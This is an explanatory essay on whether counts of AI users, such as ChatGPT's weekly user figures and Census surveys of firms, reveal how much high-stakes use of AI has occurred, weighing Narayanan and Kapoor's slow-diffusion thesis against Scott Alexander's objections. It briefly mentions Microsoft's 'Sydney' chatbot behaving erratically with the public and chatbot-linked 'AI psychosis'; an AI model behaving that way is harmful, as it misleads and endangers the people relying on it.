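# Do AI user numbers measure high-stakes use?

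## The question and the terms it needs

Companies that make artificial intelligence (AI) systems publish counts of their users. Government statisticians and economists survey firms and workers about AI, and researchers in medicine, finance and law study its use in places such as hospitals, banks and courts. The company counts run to hundreds of millions of people or more, while the surveys mostly show slower and narrower adoption. People who study AI safety want to know how much use so far has been of the kind in which a mistake could kill, injure or ruin someone, and how much anyone has learned from it. Neither the companies nor the people running the surveys set out to measure this.

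On 29 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the company's developer conference that 1.2 billion people use its chatbot, ChatGPT, every week, according to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026). Tran (2026), in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis article *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, used Census Bureau data to put the share of US businesses using AI at 22% at the end of July. That share rose to 24.6% in the survey round that ended on 4 October, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tracker of the Census figures by the consultancy Kent Applied. The survey asks whether a business used AI in the past two weeks "in any business function", according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), so using it to draft an email would count.

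Both figures can be right, because OpenAI counts people worldwide and the Census Bureau counts US businesses. A four-person roofing company counts as much as a hospital chain in the Census Bureau's headline share. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses Census data from November 2025 to January 2026, reports that share as 18% of firms, but 32% when firms are weighted by their number of workers. Chatbot use at home should not appear in any firm's answer, and some use at work does not appear either, for reasons explained below.

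The two figures also share a weakness. They don't distinguish light use from heavy use, or measure what would have happened if the output had been wrong. OpenAI's figure counts weekly active users, meaning people or accounts that used the product at least once in a week. Someone who asked for one poem counts the same as someone who spent forty hours on a lawsuit. Likewise, a firm that used AI to edit one memo gives the same "yes" as a firm that runs its claims department on AI.

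### A nurse with a chatbot on her phone

A nurse may have a chatbot on her phone while working in a hospital that has approved none. Whether "AI is in use" at that hospital depends on which of four terms we mean by it.

Deployment means making an AI system available to people who could use it. The chatbot's maker deployed it to the nurse on the day she could first download the app, but the hospital has not deployed any AI system. Deploying software is quick and cheap, and far more people can have access to it than use it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor report in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that almost a year after the release of ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

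Adoption is a decision by a person, team or firm to use a technology. This definition is close to the one Narayanan and Kapoor use in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The nurse has adopted the chatbot, but her employer has not. If the chatbot is ChatGPT, OpenAI counts her among its weekly users. If the hospital uses no other AI, whoever fills in its Census Bureau form can truthfully answer that it does not use AI. This is one reason surveys of employees may find more AI use than surveys of managers, a possibility raised in Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening*.

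Her situation is probably not rare. MH&L News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports on a survey of small-business workers by Ipsos and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation. In that survey, 19% said AI adoption at their organisation had come mostly from employees exploring tools on their own, while 11% credited guidance from the organisation. The split in hospitals could well be different.

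Diffusion is the wider process by which adoption spreads and work, rules and habits change around it. At the nurse's hospital, her colleagues would take up chatbots too, the hospital would buy a version it can supervise and connect it to patient records, managers would rewrite the procedure for handing over patients at the end of a shift, and somebody would settle who is liable for a bad answer. Very little of this follows automatically from her decision to install an app. A Goldman Sachs survey of small firms found a wide gap between adoption and integration. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of the owners used AI, but only 18% of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations, and about 74% had no formal policy on how staff should use it. All the respondents were alumni of a Goldman Sachs training programme, so the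 86% is no guide to small firms in general.

The last of the four words, intensity, means how much a user uses the technology, which one can measure in hours, messages or the share of tasks. The nurse counts as one weekly user whether she checks the spelling of a drug once a week or checks every care plan with the chatbot. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms actively use AI and that more than two thirds of the executives regularly use it themselves, for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Intensity can also rise while the number of users stays the same. OpenAI's own data on individual plans show people using ChatGPT more often and for a broader range of tasks over time (*How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, 2026).

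### What makes a use high-stakes

High-stakes use is use in which a wrong output could plausibly lead to death, injury, loss of liberty, serious financial loss or failure of an essential service. Three things about a use matter here: how severe the worst plausible result is, whether the system advises or acts, and whether a competent person checks the output. A system advises if a person reads its output and then decides, and acts if it makes the decision or carries it out itself. A competent person has the knowledge, information and time to spot an error.

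Severity alone determines whether a use counts as high-stakes. The other two affect how likely a wrong output is to cause harm. A well-checked use can still be high-stakes under this definition. If the definition included checking, nobody could classify a use without first knowing how well the check works, which is usually what is in dispute. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor similarly ask for measures of adoption that separate high-consequence from low-consequence applications, and tools that augment a worker from tools that replace one.

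Four uses show how the lines cut.

| Use | Worst plausible result of a wrong output | Advises or acts | Check by a competent person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday plan | A missed connection or a wasted booking | Advises | The traveller can look most of it up |
| Question about chest pain | Death from an untreated heart attack | Advises | None, unless the person also contacts a clinician |
| Transcribed clinical note | Injury or death from a wrong dose or a missing allergy | Drafts a record on which others act | The clinician who was in the room, if she reads it through |
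| Automated loan refusal | Serious financial loss, for some applicants | Acts | None before the refusal goes out |

The same person may ask for the holiday plan and ask about chest pain on the same evening. A count of users can't distinguish the two requests, and a count of messages records them only as two messages. Both uses are advisory. But a traveller can check a suggested train against the timetable, while a frightened person with chest pain usually can't tell good advice from bad. If the nurse asked the same chatbot the same question about a patient, the severity would be the same, but the nurse would be much better able to check the answer.

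The stakes of planning a holiday can also rise. If a traveller uses an agent, an AI system that takes a series of actions with software tools, to make the bookings, its mistakes can cost money. For most people, those mistakes would still fall well below the threshold for high-stakes use. Narayanan and Kapoor class booking travel as far less consequential than driving, but costly enough that developers can't let agents learn by trial and error on real customers.

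The clinical note is harder to classify. AI as Normal Technology, by Narayanan and Kapoor, uses transcription as its example of a mundane task in a high-risk profession. It cites an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, and objects that this total mixes transcribing dictated notes with more serious uses, such as asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. About 12% of doctors reported that second use in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the headline figure misleads. They also concede in a footnote that even transcription has risks, and it does count as high-stakes by the definition above, because a later doctor who has never met the patient may prescribe from the note. It is less alarming than the chest-pain question because the clinician heard the conversation and can correct the text, but much depends on whether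 busy clinicians read what they sign.

Unlike everyone else in the table, the refused loan applicant need not be a user of any AI product. She may never have opened a chatbot, in which case no count of weekly users would include her. The system that turned her down may not resemble a chatbot either. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 applications that predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as criminal risk prediction and insurance risk prediction, and found that most used decades-old statistical techniques. Tran notes that "AI" in the Census survey covers older technology such as machine learning and voice recognition as well as chatbots, so a lender could answer yes because it uses a credit model unrelated to the products in the news. Evidence about that model's failures would not easily apply to ChatGPT.

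### Exposure and safety learning

Exposure is the amount of use in which a given harm could occur. The rate of that harm is the number of times it occurs divided by the exposure. A billion requests for holiday plans therefore add nothing to the exposure for missed heart attacks.

The denominator matters even when no harm has occurred. If a harm has not occurred in *n* independent uses, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below roughly 3/*n*. A thousand chest-pain questions without a death would therefore only rule out rates above about 3 in 1,000, which is a terrible safety record for a medical product. A million without a death would lower that limit to about 3 in a million. This assumes that somebody would have noticed each death and connected it to the chatbot. If observers catch only one harm in ten, the rate they calculate will on average be a tenth of the true one.

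Safety learning has two parts. One is reducing the harm per unit of exposure by noticing and correcting failures, and the other is learning what that rate of harm is. A hospital could learn more about the rate before reducing it, for example by discovering that a tool is more dangerous than it believed.

Ordinary public use produces some of this learning. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, "Sydney", behaved erratically in long conversations with members of the public. Narayanan and Kapoor observe in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that its developers had evidently not anticipated conversations of more than a handful of turns. Other failures appear only in the setting where they do damage, so casual chatbot use would not expose them. The same essay describes a tool that the medical software company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed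 highly accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals.

People often forecast AI accidents by using past technologies as a guide. A forecaster might look at how long aircraft, nuclear reactors or new drugs were in use before their first serious disasters, and how quickly the harm rate fell afterwards, then ask where AI is on the same path. Calendar years are a poor unit for this comparison because they don't measure how much relevant use there was. Suppose the forecaster finds few serious accidents since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If hospitals, banks and power companies relied heavily on such systems throughout that time, and would have noticed the failures, the record is real evidence of safety and the forecast should come down. If nearly all of the use was for emails and holiday plans, the record is weak evidence, just as four years of taxiing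 around an airfield would be weak evidence that an aircraft is safe to fly. The amount of relevant use also matters when accidents do happen, since ten deaths in ten thousand relevant uses should lead to a very different forecast from ten deaths in a billion. The forecaster therefore has to estimate relevant use before using the analogy, and a total of weekly users is the easiest number to find.

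People disagree about whether user counts help measure high-stakes use. On the slow-diffusion view, which draws on Narayanan and Kapoor, the use that matters most happens inside institutions and spreads only as fast as organisations, professions and laws change, which takes decades. On this view, a count of chatbot users is a poor guide both to the harm AI could do now and to how much safety learning has happened.

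On the consumer-exposure view, private use on this scale already includes many questions about illness, law, money and despair, and no professional checks most of the answers. AI can therefore seriously harm people before any institution adopts it, and user counts, though crude, indicate exposure that surveys of firms leave out.

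## The argument that consequential use spreads slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the slow-diffusion view in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity and the internet, which changed most of economic life but took decades to do it. They think even very fast progress in AI research would reach society slowly, because so much has to happen between a research result and its effects. They were arguing against people who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to arrive soon and transform society quickly.

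### Four stages, each with its own delay

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan divides the path from research to social change into four stages.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps its users | Systems that can do a task often can't do it reliably |
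| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users have to learn the product, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

A count of weekly users belongs in the third row at best.

The argument depends least on the first row. Narayanan and Kapoor say in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that their conclusion would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, because benefits and risks come mainly from using AI. They also think that AI researchers tend to follow one another, and point out that the field sidelined neural networks, the basis of today's systems, for decades.

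Turning a method into a product takes longer when errors have serious consequences. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle, in which better software let them drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. That took more than two decades, because developers could expand the driving conditions only as far as safety allowed. Much of an organisation's knowledge is also unwritten, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect that developers will have to repeat the cycle in each sector, and sometimes in each organisation.

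Even when a product is free and available to everyone on the first day, early adoption takes time because users have to change their habits and learn where the product fails. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore discount a survey that found 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, because most of them used it so little that it took up only a small share of work hours.

The argument's main precedent for adaptation is electrification, as studied by the economic historian Paul David. Productivity statistics showed little benefit from electric power for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Electrification alone did not make factories much more efficient. The gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also meant giving workers more autonomy and changing how they were hired and trained.

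The history of electrification is good evidence that economic benefits can take decades, but it is weaker evidence about harm. Bad wiring could burn down a house as soon as the house was connected, long before factory owners redesigned their plants around electric motors. If AI follows the same course, it could cause serious injuries well before it brings economic gains.

### The claim that safety slows consequential use further

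Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate argument about high-stakes tasks. The more complex a model is, the harder it is to predict how it will behave outside testing, so careful organisations are slow to adopt it. They cite Epic's sepsis tool as a cautionary example. Regulators often enforce this caution, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that slow diffusion "will continue to be the norm in high-consequence tasks". They add that governments can and must regulate new consequential uses as they appear, so the prediction depends partly on governments doing so.

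Their evidence comes from a survey they carried out with two colleagues, *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023). They searched 387 articles, reports, web pages and modelling contests for "predictive optimization", their term for using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then using the prediction to make a decision about that person. They found 47 potential applications. One is COMPAS, which predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again or fail to appear in court, and so informs bail decisions. Another helps a county in Pennsylvania decide which families to investigate for child maltreatment.

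Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in the 2025 essay that most of these applications use simple models, mainly regression, which fits a weighted formula to past cases. Organisations rarely use more complex methods such as random forests, which combine many decision trees. Narayanan and Kapoor found no use of transformers, the kind of neural network behind chatbots. They concluded that diffusion in these fields lags decades behind innovation, and that safety is a major reason.

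The survey is weaker support for this than it first appears. The essay gives no count behind "most". An application could be listed because an organisation used it, but also because it appeared in a data-science contest or an academic paper suggested it. The absence of chatbots is unsurprising, given the survey's timing and definition. Wang and colleagues did their first round of coding in March 2022 and their second in February 2023, when ChatGPT was about three months old. Their definition covers only tools used to predict a person's future and make decisions about them on that basis, so it excludes a doctor asking a chatbot to check a treatment plan.

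Safety may not be the main reason older methods persist, either. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, found more complex machine learning only slightly better than regression and kept regression because people can interpret it. In another study that Wang and colleagues cite, a simple model with two inputs predicted reoffending nearly as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137. Much of people's lives is hard to predict with any method. If a newer model barely improves on an older one, a buyer has little reason to switch, even if both are safe. This explanation wouldn't apply to chatbots, which do many things that regression can't.

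More importantly, we can't tell from a technique's age how many consequential decisions it makes. The same survey found that predictive optimization was already in wide use, and Wang and colleagues report that the lender Upstart claims to fully automate about three quarters of its loan decisions. They also describe a predictive algorithm that the Netherlands began using in 2013 to detect welfare fraud. It led to false accusations against 30,000 parents, some of whom ended up owing hundreds of thousands of euros, and the prime minister and his cabinet eventually resigned. So although the survey is some evidence that new techniques are slow to reach consequential decisions, it is almost no evidence that high-stakes automation is rare.

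### "Deployment is not diffusion"

In a September 2025 guide to their position, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor answered people who cite user numbers against them. They wrote that "deployment is not diffusion" and argued that what matters is how many people use a new capability, for how long and for what. They also reject the well-known chart of ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, because two months is too short for people to change how they work.

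Narayanan and Kapoor also offer an explanation for why AI seems to be spreading so fast. In the 1990s people got used to the internet gradually, as computers became cheaper and connections faster. AI companies now release each new capability to everyone at the same time, so people constantly have to decide whether to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this has probably sped up diffusion only slightly, because people usually decide not to use the new capability.

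One of the guide's examples suggests that those decisions matter less than it argues. Hardly anyone used ChatGPT's "thinking" models until OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which chose the model automatically. The guide reports that use of them then rose dramatically. Users didn't have to learn anything or change a habit. A company can change what hundreds of millions of people use by changing a default in its product, but makers of electric motors could not change factories this way.

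Their reply about high-risk professions is stronger. They argue that most tasks are mundane even in medicine or law, so a high rate of AI use among professionals doesn't show that the use is risky. They consider it sensible for doctors to ask a chatbot for a second opinion, because even an unreliable system can help someone spot an error. They also expect malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation to prevent widespread irresponsible use.

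That is enough to show that "most doctors use AI" doesn't imply "most doctors use AI dangerously". But a total that mixes dictation with diagnosis, as the American Medical Association's does, can't show that dangerous use is rare either. The protections on Narayanan and Kapoor's list cover professionals, while most chatbot users are members of the public. Chatbots can harm these users without any institution adopting AI, and in the same guide Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some of these harms, such as "AI psychosis", took most observers by surprise.

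### Alexander's objection

Scott Alexander, a doctor and blogger, co-wrote AI 2027, a scenario in which AI speeds up AI research until it far exceeds human ability. He answered Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay in 2025, in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. His main objection is that they looked at the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace.

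Alexander points out that a hospital that wants a sepsis predictor has to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars, connect the tool to its computer systems and train its doctors. Even the most aggressive adopters are fairly careful. A doctor, by contrast, can type a treatment plan into a chatbot and ask whether it misses anything. Alexander says that he and a growing number of his colleagues do this regularly. He considers it a deeper use of AI than reading a sepsis score, and it has mostly bypassed the institutions. He thinks this was possible because chatbots are general and somewhat humanlike, so a lawyer can consult one much as she would consult a paralegal, whereas nobody could have brought a criminal-risk model to work that way.

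Alexander supports this with several surveys. By his account, 76% of doctors in one study had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year, and 51% of government employees in another survey used AI daily or several times a week. These figures have the weakness that Narayanan and Kapoor would later describe. A lawyer who summarises a long document and a lawyer who has a chatbot write her brief would both be among the 79%. The figure for doctors does at least concern a consequential task, but it is about six times the 12% who reported asking for a second opinion on a diagnosis in the American Medical Association's survey. Alexander doesn't give the sample or the wording of the question, so it would be unwise to rely much on the higher number. His own experience is good evidence that such use happens, but it is little help in estimating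 how common it is.

Alexander also objects to measuring importance in hours. He notes that four popular AI models, when asked how to set tariffs, recommended the same odd calculation that seemed to lie behind the rates President Trump imposed on other countries. The government denied using AI, and the suspicion is unconfirmed. But he is right that if a staff member did get the rates from a chatbot, one session would have been enough. Measures of intensity separate habitual use from curiosity better than user counts do, but they can still miss a single request with major consequences.

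His claim that aggressive adopters determine the speed for everyone goes too far. They come close to doing so for advice, because exposure depends on total use, and a minority of enthusiastic doctors can add a lot of exposure while the typical hospital has approved nothing. But enthusiasm has much less effect on systems that act inside an institution, since a doctor can't connect a chatbot to the hospital's drug pumps without the hospital's permission.

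Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer Alexander point by point. They wrote in the September 2025 guide that his response "mostly talks past us", and that the points he treats as cruxes are not cruxes for them. Their first main example was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. Alexander's argument depends heavily on it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the technology, such as laws and slow organisations, although they concede in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. Their second was the speed of diffusion, on which they made the brief points described above and promised a longer analysis.

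They have a reasonable complaint about the first example. A forecast that AI will soon improve itself doesn't answer the view that such improvement wouldn't remove the bottlenecks. On diffusion, though, Alexander does engage with their argument. He says that their survey examined tools which only institutions could adopt, and that people have since started using AI without going through institutions. That objection doesn't depend on whether recursive self-improvement ever happens, and pointing out that many professional tasks are mundane doesn't answer it.

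*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, makes a different objection. It argues that the slowness of institutions is a fact about institutions, not about AI, and grants that Narayanan and Kapoor may be completely right about diffusion. That is a fair point about how far AI could eventually transform human life, but to judge how much high-stakes use has taken place in hospitals and banks, we need to know how fast institutions move. The post also argues that social media, search and smartphones, which took off in years, are better comparisons for AI than personal computers. For private use, search seems the closest of these, because anyone could start using it to look up an illness without reorganising anything.

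### From tools that institutions buy to chatbots that people bring

The evidence from predictive tools applies to chatbots only if whatever slowed the spread of those tools also slows high-stakes use of chatbots.

A doctor can use a chatbot on a phone without the hospital approving it, buying it or connecting it to patient records. Testing is still difficult, and probably harder than for a sepsis predictor, because people can ask a chatbot about anything. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that Google seemingly never tested its Gemini image generator on historical figures before releasing it. The difficulty of testing can delay the use of a sepsis predictor, because somebody at the hospital has to approve the tool first. People start using a chatbot without that approval and find its failures as they go, so the difficulty of testing no longer slows use and is instead a reason to worry.

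Narayanan and Kapoor also argue in the original essay that an AI system will have to prove reliable where less is at stake before anyone lets it make consequential decisions. That is a plausible account of how a cautious organisation, such as a power company, would behave. It doesn't describe someone who used a chatbot for recipes last week and asks it about chest pain tonight. She may well trust it because the recipes were good, even though good recipes don't show that its medical advice is reliable.

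Liability and professional codes still apply when a doctor uses a chatbot on her phone. But they mostly take effect after something has gone wrong, and only if somebody traces the harm to the chatbot's answer. Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with social media to show why tracing harm matters. When a self-driving car crashes, people can usually tell that the product failed, and the company's reputation suffers at once. They think this helps explain why Waymo did better than Cruise and Uber, which were less careful. Social media feeds also run on a kind of AI, and critics blame them for many social ills, but researchers still dispute how much harm they cause. Social media companies neglected safety, and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

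Private advice from a chatbot looks more like social media in this respect. Other people don't see the conversation, the person makes the final decision, and an illness that worsens could have worsened anyway. If safety slows use mainly where failures are visible, it should slow private advice much less than it slowed self-driving cars.

The case for slow diffusion is therefore strongest for systems that institutions must install and that act on their own, such as software that adjusts a drug dose or controls part of a power grid. It is weaker for advice that professionals seek without telling their employers. The survey of predictive tools gives almost no reason to expect slow growth in the public's use of AI for questions about health, law and money.

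### Attackers don't wait for institutions

In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson's essay *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. By their account, Thompson accepts that AI will change the labour market slowly, citing average economic growth and US unemployment below 5%, but is much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

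They responded that they had never used slow diffusion to argue that misuse would be slow. They wrote that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption to ...". The danger of misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society prepares. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies with weak defences to be at real risk. Someone could use AI to attack a hospital even if the hospital has not adopted any AI itself.

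This is less of a retreat than it might seem, because the 2025 essay had already treated misuse separately. But it limits what anyone can infer from slow adoption. Attackers can move quickly because they don't need an institution's consent. A frightened person asking about chest pain doesn't need it either, so the same reasoning seems to apply equally to accidents in private use, though Narayanan and Kapoor apply it only to deliberate misuse.

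### What would count against the thesis

The broadest version of Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is hard to test. In their September 2025 guide, they describe its core as the long causal chain between AI capabilities and social effects, and admit that many readers find this almost tautological. They also say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about the thesis, since it concerns what happens after a model exists.

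The prediction about high-stakes tasks is much easier to test. In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had not yet seen rapid adoption in consequential tasks "even in the absence of regulation", and named the adoption rate of new applications as a key metric. A clear counterexample would be a high-stakes task that many people handed over to AI within a year or two, without long trials or a reorganisation of the work. One possible measure is the share of doctors who ask a chatbot about diagnoses. It rose by one percentage point between 2023 and 2024, which fits the prediction but doesn't test it, because the prediction was made afterwards. If most doctors were doing this within a few years, in hospitals that had changed nothing else, that would suggest the delays Narayanan and Kapoor describe don't apply to advice.

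Stronger evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor would be lenders, insurers or hospitals soon letting language models make decisions that nobody reviewed. Even institutions would then be moving faster than the thesis allows. A rise in use in such settings soon after each new model came out would also count against them, because it would mean better technology was removing obstacles they believe it can't remove. Growth in ChatGPT's weekly users would not settle the question, because the total could double without one more doctor, lender or grid operator relying on it.

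## What weekly user and message counts record

We can conclude little from growth in weekly users, partly because of how OpenAI counts them. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) explains the method in a footnote. Six of the paper's seven authors worked at OpenAI. The company counts people who log in by distinct email address. Since April 2024 people have also been able to use ChatGPT without an account, and OpenAI counts them by browser cookie, a small file that lets a website recognise a returning browser. Someone with two email addresses can therefore count as two users, as can someone who opens ChatGPT on a phone and a laptop without logging in. Chatterji and colleagues expect the count to be somewhat higher than the true number of people.

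The weekly count of ChatGPT users also understates how many people use OpenAI's models, because it leaves out people who use them only through other companies' products. Altman said in October 2025 that four million developers had built with OpenAI, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). WildChat, a public collection of conversations that researchers study, came from a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's models but was not ChatGPT.

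Newer products make it less clear what counts as using ChatGPT. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that run all the time and act without a prompt, and has since switched them on by default in its large business customers' workspaces. If a dot monitors someone's calendar all week and she never opens the app, it isn't clear whether she counts as an active user.

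### From 100 million to 1.2 billion

At a press briefing on 2 December 2026, OpenAI again said that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users. *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists the company's earlier statements, most of which appear below.

| Date | Weekly users of ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million |
| August 2024 | 200 million |
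| December 2024 | 300 million |
| February 2025 | 400 million |
| End of March 2025 | 500 million |
| July 2025 | About 700 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million |
| February 2026 | Over 900 million |
| End of August 2026 | Over 1 billion |
| September to October 2026 | 1.2 billion |

OpenAI tends to announce round numbers, so the table is only a rough guide to growth between announcements. Chatterji and colleagues, who had internal data, counted almost 350 million users at the end of November 2024, two years after the launch. Executives' looser remarks are less reliable. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 Altman suggested the user base had doubled in a few weeks, after a new feature for making pictures in the style of the animator Hayao Miyazaki went viral. Doubling February's 400 million would have meant 800 million, a figure OpenAI didn't announce until October.

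The company has also changed what it counts. In April 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, gave a combined weekly figure of nearly a billion users for ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, according to Telecom Live's *Nearly a billion people now use ChatGPT and Codex weekly*. In June the company reported one billion monthly users for ChatGPT, and on 31 July it claimed "more than one billion active users" of its models. The passage quoted by CTV News does not give the period for the July figure.

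A monthly count includes anyone who used the product at least once that month, so it should be well above the weekly count unless nearly everyone returns every week. ChatGPT already had over 900 million weekly users in February, so if the June figure used the same method, at least nine in ten of that month's users were active in a typical week. That seems high for a product that many people use casually, and rounding or a difference in method is a more likely explanation. The jump from "over 1 billion" at the end of August to 1.2 billion a month later is also hard to interpret. Growth may have surged, the August figure may have been well out of date, or OpenAI may have widened the count.

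User counts are even less reliable for comparing rival products. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) notes that Meta claimed a billion monthly users for Meta AI, which it had built into WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, and that some of them may have triggered it once by accident. Polls avoid part of this problem because pollsters can ask the same question about every product. In Epoch AI's poll of US registered voters, about 35% had used ChatGPT in the past week and 24% had used Google's Gemini, while Meta AI was far behind both. The poll doesn't measure Meta AI's use abroad, where WhatsApp is more popular.

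Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, disclosed about 40 million customers when it went public in November 2026, without separating people from businesses. By Mediasat's account, it took in $17 billion in its latest quarter, against about $10 billion for OpenAI. One business customer can have thousands of staff, so 40 million customers and 1.2 billion users are not comparable. But Anthropic took in more money with a far smaller reported count, which is a strong hint that a small part of AI's users accounts for much of the use.

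### What people send to ChatGPT

Chatterji and colleagues provide the most detailed public account of how people use ChatGPT. They took one message from each of about 1.1 million randomly selected conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. A program removed personal details, and a language model then sorted the messages, using up to ten earlier messages in the conversation as context. The researchers did not read any of these messages, but they checked the model's labels against human labels on WildChat conversations.

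The sample covers only the Free, Plus and Pro plans for individuals, not the plans for businesses and schools, so it would leave out bank staff who use ChatGPT through their employer's plan. It also leaves out deleted conversations, banned accounts, and people who were logged out, said they were under 18 or had refused to let OpenAI train on their messages. These exclusions protect privacy, but they could bias estimates of high-stakes use, because someone who asks about an overdose or a crime has more reason than most to log out first or delete the conversation.

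By July 2025, 700 million ChatGPT users were sending 18 billion messages a week. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Work messages also grew, from 213 million to 716 million a day, but other messages rose eightfold, from 238 million to 1.9 billion. David Deming, a Harvard economist and co-author of the paper, writes in his newsletter forklightning that more than two thirds of the growth in non-work use happened within groups of users who signed up at the same time. So non-work use grew mainly because existing users found more uses outside work, and less because new users had different interests.

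The mix of topics changed too.

| Topic | What it includes | July 2024 | Mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | How-to advice, tutoring, creative ideas, health and fitness | 29% | 29% |
| Writing | Editing, translation, summaries, personal messages | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking information | Facts, products, recipes | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help | Programming, calculation, data analysis | 12% | About 5% |
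| Multimedia | Making and analysing images | 2% | Just over 7% |

Over the whole period, programming made up 4.2% of messages, and relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9%. Other chatbots have different users. Chatterji and colleagues cite research that put programming at 33% of work-related conversations with Claude, although it used a different method.

OpenAI built the categories to understand how people use its product, and they are nearly useless for sorting messages by stakes. The topics combine 24 narrower categories. One of these covers health, fitness, beauty and self-care, so it includes questions about both chest pain and hair dye. None of the 24 is for law or money. A message counted as "editing" could be about a birthday card or a witness statement.

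A second classification sorts messages by what the user wants, which is closer to the distinction between advising and acting. About 49% of messages were "Asking" (requests for information or advice), 40% were "Doing" (requests for ChatGPT to produce something, such as an email or code), and 11% were "Expressing". Asking, which is roughly advisory use, had grown to about 52% by late June 2025. But the category includes questions with very different stakes. The classifier's instructions give as examples both "Who was president after Lincoln?" and a question about choosing a health plan, where a wrong answer could be expensive.

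The study also matched some users to public data on their jobs and ranked the kinds of work their messages involved. Among health professionals, recording information came first, and making decisions and solving problems came second. These were personal accounts, like the one on the nurse's phone. The ranking suggests that such use is a normal part of what these professionals do with ChatGPT at work. However, a decision about a staff rota would count as much as one about a patient, and the matched users may not be typical.

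Chatterji and colleagues also tried to measure quality, using another classifier to detect satisfaction or annoyance in the user's next message. By July 2025, it found more than four good exchanges for every bad one. This is weak evidence about safety, because a user who can judge whether a rewritten email sounds right may still thank the chatbot for confident, wrong advice about a drug.

### Twenty-six messages a week

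Dividing 18 billion messages by 700 million users gives about 26 messages per user per week. A year earlier the figure was closer to 16, based on June 2024's messages and the 200 million users OpenAI announced that August. So ChatGPT gained users, and the average user also sent more messages. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that people send about 50% more messages a day six months after joining, so use per person probably rose further that year.

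The average weekly message count may be typical of hardly any users. Suppose nine users in ten sent 5 messages a week and the tenth sent 215. The mean would still be 26, but the heavy users would send more than four fifths of all messages. If everyone sent 26, exposure to harm from long or obsessive use would be very different. Epoch AI says it doesn't know how much of ChatGPT's total output goes to a small group of "power users", and OpenAI would have to publish the distribution to settle the question.

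Messages are an awkward unit because people can split the same request into one message or many. In one of the study's examples, a user asks for cultural activities to do with teenagers and then types "10 more", which counts as a second message. A frightened person might describe her symptoms in one long message or in fifteen short ones. Time spent has different flaws, but it does reflect long sessions. Epoch AI reports that ChatGPT app users spent 17 minutes a day in the app in November 2025, up about 6% since March, while Gemini's users averaged 11 minutes, more than double their earlier figure.

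### The chart of 100 million users in two months

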